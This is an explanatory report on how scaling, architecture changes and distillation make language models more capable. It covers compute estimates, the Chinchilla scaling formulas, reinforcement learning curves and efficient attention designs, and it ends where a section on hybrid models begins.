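# Scaling, New Architectures and Distillation as Routes to More Capable AI Models

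## What scaling, architecture and distillation are

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text and, with further training, can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Developers have three main ways to make such a model more capable. They can scale it up, which means training it with more computation, usually by enlarging it and giving it more text. They can change its architecture, the design of the network that makes the predictions. Or they can use distillation, which means training it on what a stronger model produces. A developer who wants a better model therefore has to decide whether to spend money on more computation, on the search for a new design, or on one very large model used mainly to train smaller ones.

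### How developers make a language model

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3, describes a list of 128,000 tokens. With this list, a token in English text averages just under four characters, a bit shorter than a typical word. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next.

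Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Parameters start out more or less random, and training consists of adjusting them.

Most of the adjustment to a model's parameters happens in pretraining. The model works through trillions of tokens, largely from the internet, and predicts each one from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

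Pretraining produces a "base model", which has learned a great deal but only continues text. Post-training makes it usable. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from human judgments or, in mathematics and programming, from a simple check of whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. The second variant, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has done much to produce models that reason step by step before they answer. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Most of the careful measurements of scaling, however, concern pretraining.

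Loss measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if one tenth, and zero if the model was certain of it. Lower is better, but the average can't reach zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict the loss from a model's size, its data and its compute.

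Lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model, though. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

### Counting compute

"Compute" in what follows means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, and describes chips.) For pretraining there is a rule of thumb simple enough to use on the back of an envelope:

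training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The derivation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much computation, so it adds another 4. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that the backward pass has to compute two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the network, and that each takes about as much work as the forward pass.

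A recent model shows the rule at work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro is a mixture of experts, a type of network in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so that just 49 billion parameters are active for any one token. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of models), only the active ones count:

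6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who put in all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would get an answer about 33 times too high.

The approximation is close enough for most purposes, since estimates for models whose makers publish few details are far rougher. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists DeepMind's Gopher model at 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, from which the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper's own figure for Gopher's training is 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 14 percent more. By comparison, Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is probably within a factor of three.

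The rule becomes inaccurate for very long texts because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text while the number of parameters stays the same. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, a model with the dimensions of the largest Llama 3 would use as much computation on those comparisons as on everything else once a text reached roughly 200,000 tokens.

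Running a trained model takes only the forward pass, which uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A model with a tenth of the active parameters therefore costs about a tenth as much to run, and the savings add up when a model is heavily used. This is why developers want small models, and why they might pay for a large teacher that few customers ever use.

### The transformer

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. Each layer first applies attention. The network compares a "query" computed from one token with a "key" computed from each of the others, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and gives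 the token a weighted sum of the others' "values". This lets a pronoun take in information from the noun it refers to, however far back that noun is. In a model that generates text, a mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. The original transformer used six layers to read a sentence and six more to write the translation; the largest Llama 3 has 126. Older recurrent networks read a text one token at a time because each step needed the result of the previous one. A transformer can process every position of a training text at once, which suits chips built for parallel calculation. This made large-scale training practical, which suggests that the effects of architecture and scale are hard to separate.

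### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Its original purpose was to transfer what a "cumbersome" model has learned to a small one that is cheap enough to offer to many users. The student may see the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer or only the text the teacher wrote.

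### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually compare the benefit of a better method with that of more compute by using the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If an old design needs 3 × 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new design needs 1 × 10²², the gain is 3. A developer can use the new design to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or use the full 3 × 10²² FLOP to train a better model, which the old design would have needed more compute to match.

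Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain more strictly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method uses compute C, the gain is the number f for which the new method performs equally well with only C/f. They write it as f(C) because it may vary with C. A method that is worth a factor of 3 in a small experiment could be worth more in a large training run, or nothing at all. Any single figure, including the 3 above, applies to one level of compute, and quoting it without stating that level causes a good deal of confusion about AI progress.

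This measure fits distillation badly because the result depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. In a newsletter essay on software progress, Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a student of Google's BERT model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That is a gain of more than 30-fold if BERT's own training is left out. If it is included, the total is 103 percent of BERT's compute for a slightly weaker model, so there is no gain unless the same teacher serves many students or already existed for other reasons. Epoch AI also notes that distillation mostly lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute, a limit the gain figure doesn't show. A better architecture can go further. If the largest model anyone has trained used 10²⁵ FLOP, a better architecture would let developers use the same amount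 of compute to train a more capable model than any before it.

### Where people disagree

Some researchers think scale is the main driver of capability and that design details matter little once a decent transformer is in place. The classic statement of this view comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who found that performance depends strongly on scale and only weakly on the model's shape. When they kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss barely changed. This experiment varied only the shape of a transformer, so it tells us little about other kinds of network. Meta took a similar approach with Llama 3, keeping a standard transformer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits the improvement over earlier versions mainly to better and more varied data and to a larger training run, of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

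The opposing view is that transformers must eventually be replaced. The most concrete argument for it is the amount of compute that attention needs. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's engineers call this a fundamental constraint on models that reason at length, but they kept the transformer and compressed its attention. On a text of a million tokens, their V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the compute per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. Heavy compute use is therefore a reason to modify attention. Showing that modification will not be enough would require identifying something that transformers cannot do at any size. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect current training techniques to plateau, but that concern is broader, and a new architecture would not necessarily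 resolve it.

Some doubt that the routes can be separated at all. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the efficiency gain from a new algorithm depends on the scale at which a developer uses it. If so, there is no single answer to how much of a model's capability came from design and how much from compute, just as one cannot say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. For example, DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on a very large scale, changed the transformer's attention and the links between its layers, and then trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding and distilled them into one model. Its test scores reflect the combined effect of all these choices.

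Some gains come from better selection of training data, which is neither scale nor architecture and need not involve distillation. DeepSeek released a smaller model in September 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base version performs about as well as V4-Pro's while activating at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. The report attributes this partly to better data selection. Epoch AI's essay therefore uses the term "software progress" for the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether better algorithms or better data caused it.

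### Why forecasters care

The disagreement matters beyond engineering because the routes face different obstacles. Scaling is limited by chips, electric power, and the money to buy both. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. They put the computing cost of a frontier run at around $500 million, with $1–10 billion projected for the next generation, and expect the largest runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Forecasters can estimate the supply of chips and power years ahead, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Training text seems less limiting for now. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the data available by 2030 would support runs of at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 600 times the 10²⁶ that Bengio and colleagues think the largest runs had passed by 2025.

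New architectures depend on ideas, which are hard to predict. A good one might arrive next month or not for a decade, and once published it is available to every competitor. Finding out which ideas work also takes large experiments, and therefore chips. Epoch AI's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones.

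The main limit on distillation is access to a stronger model. A company that has trained one can use it to teach as many students as it likes. Other companies must work from whatever outputs they can get from someone else's model, so their progress depends on how fast the leaders move and how freely they let others use their models. Even for the leaders, distillation is not always the better choice. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that it is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has uses beyond a single student, and only up to a certain amount of student training.

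## What more training compute buys

More training compute lowers a model's loss predictably enough for developers to plan around, but each further reduction of the same size takes far more compute than the last. Researchers most often use the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, which describes pretraining.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one equation to their final losses:

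loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is a penalty for limited size, because even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is a penalty for limited training, because the model sees only a sample of text and makes a limited number of adjustments. Together the two penalties form the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

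The constants in the original paper were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the equation again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The corrected version is:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

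DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Raising 280 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 9,580, so the size penalty is 482.01/9,580, or 0.050. The same calculation for the tokens gives a data penalty of 0.132, and the predicted loss is 2.000. The table compares Gopher with Chinchilla, a smaller model that Hoffmann's team trained on more text with the same compute, and with two hypothetical models trained with ten and a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

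| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| A hundred times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it saw. Most of its reducible loss came from the data penalty, so making it bigger would have achieved little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a model "data-limited" and calls a model too small to make full use of its training text "capacity-limited". Even if Chinchilla were enlarged without limit, its loss could not fall below 1.892 with the same 1.4 trillion training tokens.

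These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. The standard error on E is 0.03, more than half the reduction in loss from the first tenfold increase in compute. The standard error on B is 1,293, for an estimate of 2,085. The values also depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so losses from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

### Diminishing returns

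In the table, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053 and the second by only 0.035. If a developer divides compute well between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. The size of that power, the compute exponent, determines how fast returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.093, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19 percent (10^−0.093 ≈ 0.81).

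| Fit | Compute exponent | Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 19% | about 1,700× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | about 90× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 34% | about 50× |

(The last exponent follows from the corrected constants, as αβ/(α + β).)

The two estimates, 50 and 1,700, are far apart. Gundlach and colleagues note that Hoffmann's team used a different tokenizer and different data from theirs, and that an independent study using the same tokenizer as Gundlach's team found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. The transformers Gundlach's team trained were also tiny, with at most 29 million parameters. A developer therefore has to measure the exponent for their own model and data rather than look it up.

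Kaplan and colleagues fitted a simpler curve in 2020, with no floor, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the whole loss by about 11 percent. They saw no sign of the trend bending over the range they tested, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot

By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 1.3 percent lower than Gopher's. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla came out.

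Part of the explanation is that most of the loss is floor. Measured against the reducible part alone, Chinchilla's improvement is 14 percent.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide large improvements on the hard ones. Most tokens in a text are easy, such as the second half of a common word, and a mediocre model already predicts them well. Suppose one token in a hundred requires real knowledge or inference, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from one tenth to one half. The loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to 0.69, but the average over all tokens drops by only 0.016. On an exam made up of such tokens, the better model would be right half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

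Long tasks magnify small gains further. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 2 percent of steps finishes a 50-step task 36 percent of the time. Halving the error rate to 1 percent raises that to 61 percent.

Developers can't predict from any of this which abilities will improve. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) argues that researchers can test the claim that errors fall with compute, but not the claim that new abilities emerge as errors fall, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

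### Two recipes for dividing compute

Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times the text, and stop well before it had learned all it could. GPT-3, with 1.7 tokens per parameter, was close to this pattern.

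Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each when the compute budget grows tenfold. In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text, so the best size for each budget was in between, where loss was lowest.

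The formula gives the same result. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which means that one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which barely changes with scale because α and β are nearly equal. With D = 20N, compute is 120N², so N = √(C/120). For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly what Chinchilla used.

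Much of the disagreement between the two teams comes from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Developers shrink it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so the loss they read off partway through was higher than a run planned to end there would have reached. Many of their models were also very small, and Gundlach and colleagues add that Kaplan's team left some parameters out of the count. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), switching from Kaplan's recipe to the other team's cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on scale.

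Developers now depart from Hoffmann's recipe because it minimizes loss for a given training budget without accounting for the cost of running the model afterwards. Chinchilla's compute could instead train a 10-billion-parameter model on 9.8 trillion tokens. If the formula holds at that ratio of tokens to parameters, the loss would be 2.01 instead of 1.97, and the model would cost a seventh as much to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls models like this deliberately overtrained.

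A recent example is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a mixture of experts with 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion. Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens, then on 3.55 trillion more chosen to strengthen science, mathematics and coding. The total is about 960 tokens per active parameter and roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company puts the compute-optimal range for this kind of network at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, so the rule of 20 tokens per parameter applies to ordinary transformers, which use every parameter for every token.

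### Reinforcement learning

The laws above describe pretraining, and developers now put a great deal of compute into what comes after it. In reinforcement learning the usual measure is the pass rate, the share of problems the model solves, and it can't rise above 100 percent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

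pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches (A and B are unrelated to the letters in Hoffmann's formula). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to what the team measured for its best method, doubling compute from the midpoint takes the model from 50 to 80 percent of the possible gain, and a second doubling takes it to 94 percent.

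The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for these experiments. In the largest, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and continued training to 100,000. The later results were close to the curve's prediction. This is good evidence that the curve can predict the results of further training, although the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

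Different methods had different performance ceilings. In one comparison, a minor change, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind when given more. Pretraining scale also changes what reinforcement learning can achieve. A larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

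Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass rates on the training problems growing "log-linearly", so each doubling of reinforcement learning adds about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not seen. Microsoft AI reports similar gains over thousands of steps in mathematics and coding. These results are consistent with Khatri's S-curve, whose middle looks straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis. Pass rates can't exceed 100 percent, so the line must eventually bend, but it is hard to tell from the middle of the curve how soon. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that how well a straight line or an S-curve predicts results later in training depends on the mix of training problems and the kind of task.

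It's also uncertain what kind of gain this compute produces. When Cheng's team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the average number of distinct strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In mathematics, the trained model typically solved more problems on the first try but fewer when allowed 1,024 tries, as if training had mostly made it favour strategies it already had. On BoxNet, a planning task, however, first-try success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and success within 1,024 tries rose from 34 to 51 percent. Reinforcement learning seems to widen what a model can do mainly where the original model almost never succeeded.

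AI developers have sharply increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, equal to 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute. They put the increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models at more than tenfold. The Economist reported in October 2026 that American firms now use more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The Economist doesn't explain how it calculated these shares or which techniques it counted, so they are best read as a sign of the direction and rough size of the change.

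There is not yet a scaling law for dividing a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to pretraining laws leaving out later training and reinforcement learning laws treating the starting model as given. It proposes studying both stages together in chess, where a program can check every move.

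### Longer reasoning at use

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers. Letting a reasoning model write out more steps before answering usually improves its results on hard problems. OpenAI's charts for o1, reproduced in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising with both training compute and the compute used to answer. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute again.

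Unlike training, answering questions uses additional compute each time. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a 10,000-token answer from MAI-Thinking-1 takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, ignoring the extra work of attention. Ten billion such answers would use as much compute as the model's pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times more pretraining compute, but made models much more expensive to run.

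Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning. When Khatri's team raised the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, training progressed more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. Meta instead penalised Muse Spark for long thinking. On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to compress its reasoning into far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening it again. Meta also runs several copies in parallel on the same problem, to spend more compute without making users wait longer.

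### Hooker's critique and the reported slowdown

Computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide to performance. An early version of the argument appears in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which questions laws that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard, according to a summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026). Hooker adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, while results on actual tasks are often inconsistent.

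The point about tasks is sound, as Chinchilla's uneven exam results illustrate. The size comparisons are weaker evidence because parameter count doesn't measure training compute. Chinchilla used the same compute as a model four times its size and beat it because it was trained on more text. Later models also benefit from better data and methods. The leaderboard trend does show that a given amount of compute produces more capable models each year, so a fixed compute threshold will cover a shrinking share of the models that matter. It doesn't show that a developer today would gain nothing by using ten times more compute.

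Doubts about the returns to more training compute spread in late 2024, when news outlets reported that new base models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than their makers hoped. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) collected signs of a slowdown in his commentary *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. The investor Marc Andreessen had spoken of models hitting a ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that scaling laws are not laws of physics. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2, still made elementary mistakes. Marcus concluded that pure scaling had failed, and expected longer reasoning to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers.

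However, "scaling has slowed" can mean either that the loss stopped falling as the formulas predict, or that it kept falling but users noticed less benefit. The Grok example can't show that the loss departed from the formulas, because by the exponents of Gundlach and Hoffmann, 15 times the compute should cut the reducible loss by only 22 to 34 percent, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes. GPT-4.5 suggests that users noticed less benefit, since its technical gains matched the scaling laws but OpenAI still withdrew it. Diminishing returns were part of the laws from the start, but the next step had become very expensive just as reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains.

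### What developers have disclosed in 2026

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more compute in initial training was still improving models. Microsoft AI's disclosures are consistent with this. The company still plans with a power law that levels off at a floor. It fits this curve to a series of models of increasing size, starting at 365 million active parameters. Its MAI-Thinking-1 model scores 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Pretraining the model took less than a fifth of the compute that Meta used for the largest Llama 3 in 2024, so scores like these no longer require a record pretraining run.

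Meta credits Muse Spark's gains to efficiency as well. Using scaling laws fitted to small models, it estimates that its new methods can match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. It attributes this to changes in architecture, optimisation and data. Meta is also developing larger models. But *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article on the release, says Meta did not disclose details including Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture and training data. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much compute Meta used to train Muse Spark, or how much better the model would be with ten times more.

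OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the size and training compute of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't check whether loss is still falling as scaling laws predict for the most capable models of 2026.

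## How transformers are being changed, and what could replace them

Most public evidence on new architectures comes from Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models. Most of their changes to the transformer make it more efficient, either by using fewer parameters for each token or by reducing how much attention has to compute and store.

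### What attention costs

For each new token, an attention layer scores the token's query against the key of every token so far, including its own, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Suppose there are three tokens and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the layer mixes the three tokens' value vectors in proportions of 67, 24 and 9 percent.

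The thousandth token in a text therefore needs 1,000 comparisons, and a whole text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens, 2 million for 2,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million.

A model repeats all this many times. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, MiniMax's M2 has 62 layers with 48 query heads each. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer, each with its own queries. If each head uses vectors of 128 numbers, a common size, then making one comparison and weighting the matching value takes about 512 operations. Attention for each new token then takes 1.5 billion operations after 1,000 tokens of text, and 300 billion at M2's limit of 196,608 tokens.

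Memory is the other problem. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. If each of M2's 48 heads kept its own keys and values at two bytes per number, every token would add 1.5 megabytes, and a text of maximum length would fill 300 gigabytes. A provider wants to serve many such conversations on the same chips. The chips also have to read the cache again for each new token, so moving data can take longer than the arithmetic.

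### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward network that follows attention into many small ones, called experts, and leaves attention unchanged. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the highest-scoring ones and adds up their outputs. In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the router activates 6 of 128 experts.

The total number of parameters can then grow much faster than the number active for any one token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Its successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

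This saves compute but not memory. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all 2.8 trillion parameters must stay in memory, which takes about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. The experts are spread across many chips and tokens have to move between them, which is why Kimi recommends running K3 on closely linked groups of at least 64 chips. During training, a router that sends too many tokens to a few experts overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers correct for this by shifting the router's scores, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* keeps separate corrections for text and images because the two tend to be routed to different experts. How much a mixture of experts gains over an ordinary transformer also depends on the training compute.

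### Smaller caches and sparse attention

The simplest way to shrink the cache is to let heads share it. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same keys and values. M2's 48 query heads share 8 sets, which cuts its cache to a sixth, or about 50 gigabytes at full length. The heads in a group can still compute different queries, but they have to compare them with the same keys.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, goes further by having each layer store one compressed vector per token in place of the keys and values of all its heads. SGLang, a project that develops software for running models, calculates that a 93-layer version of Kimi K3 with latent attention throughout would store 105 kilobytes per token. This is 1.1 kilobytes per layer, compared with about 4 for M2's grouped-query attention. Neither method reduces the number of comparisons, so compute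 still grows with the square of text length.

Sparse attention does reduce it, by letting each token attend to only part of the text. The simplest version is a sliding window, where each token attends only to the most recent tokens, for example the last 128. Information from older tokens can reach it only indirectly, through successive layers.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a more selective method. Some layers first merge the keys and values of every few neighbouring tokens into one entry. The indexer, a scoring network that takes little compute, then rates the entries against the current token, and full attention runs only on the highest-rated. If a layer merged four tokens at a time, a million tokens would become 250,000 entries, and attention might run on a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and attend to every entry. All layers also attend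 to the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's and roughly 2 percent of what a common form of grouped-query attention would need.

V4.1-Flash also lets several layers share one cache and stores it in four-bit numbers. The cache takes up 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, so it would need almost 390 gigabytes for a million. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises V4.1-Flash's compute for each new token by only a quarter, if one gives low-precision operations less weight.

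The indexer could overlook an entry the model needs. DeepSeek's headline results can't show how often that happens, because they compare each model with its predecessor, which differs from it in training data and much else.

### Linear attention and state-space layers

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. It starts by dropping softmax, so that each earlier value counts in proportion to its score. The output for a query q is then the sum of (q · k)v over all earlier keys k and values v. The same sum can be written as Mq, where M is a matrix that the layer updates once per token:

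M ← M + vkᵀ

The layer doesn't need to revisit earlier tokens, because everything it retains about them is in M. If each key and value has 128 numbers, M has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens combined, and it stays that size as the text gets longer. Total compute therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of the length.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that the layer is less precise than softmax attention. Softmax turns scores of 10 and 5 into weights of 99.3 and 0.7 percent. Without it, the weights are 67 and 33 percent, so the layer retrieves a lot of irrelevant material even when one match is clearly best. Stored associations also interfere with each other. If a text gives a door code as 5 and later changes it to 7, and the layer stores both under the same key, reading M with that key returns their sum, 12.

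The delta rule corrects this. Before writing, the layer checks what M already returns for the key and stores only the difference:

M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets how fully the layer overwrites the old value. With β at 1 and a key of length 1, the layer finds the 5, adds 2, and returns 7 from then on. Later versions also fade old contents. Gated DeltaNet multiplies a head's whole memory by one forgetting factor, and Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each dimension of the key, so it can drop some information quickly and keep the rest. But no update rule removes the limit on capacity. A 128-by-128 matrix can reproduce at most 128 unrelated associations exactly, and a long document contains many more.

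State-space layers such as Mamba have different mathematical origins but work in much the same way. Mamba-2 fades its memory by a factor that depends on the current token, then adds the new association without checking what is already there. The report on *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot AI's test model for its new attention layer, compares the update rules in tiny two-layer networks. The networks had to reverse a random sequence, look up values by their keys, and track 64 stacks of items. Mamba-2 failed all three tasks, while Kimi Delta Attention had the highest accuracy as texts grew to 2,048 tokens. These tasks test exact recall, so they favour the delta rule more than ordinary prose would.

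Models that update a memory token by token resemble the recurrent networks that transformers displaced, but engineers have rearranged the calculation so that chips can process a block of tokens in parallel during training. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) did this for the delta rule. It also tested replacing two of the layers with ordinary attention, an early example of the hybrid designs that large models now use.

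### Hybrid models

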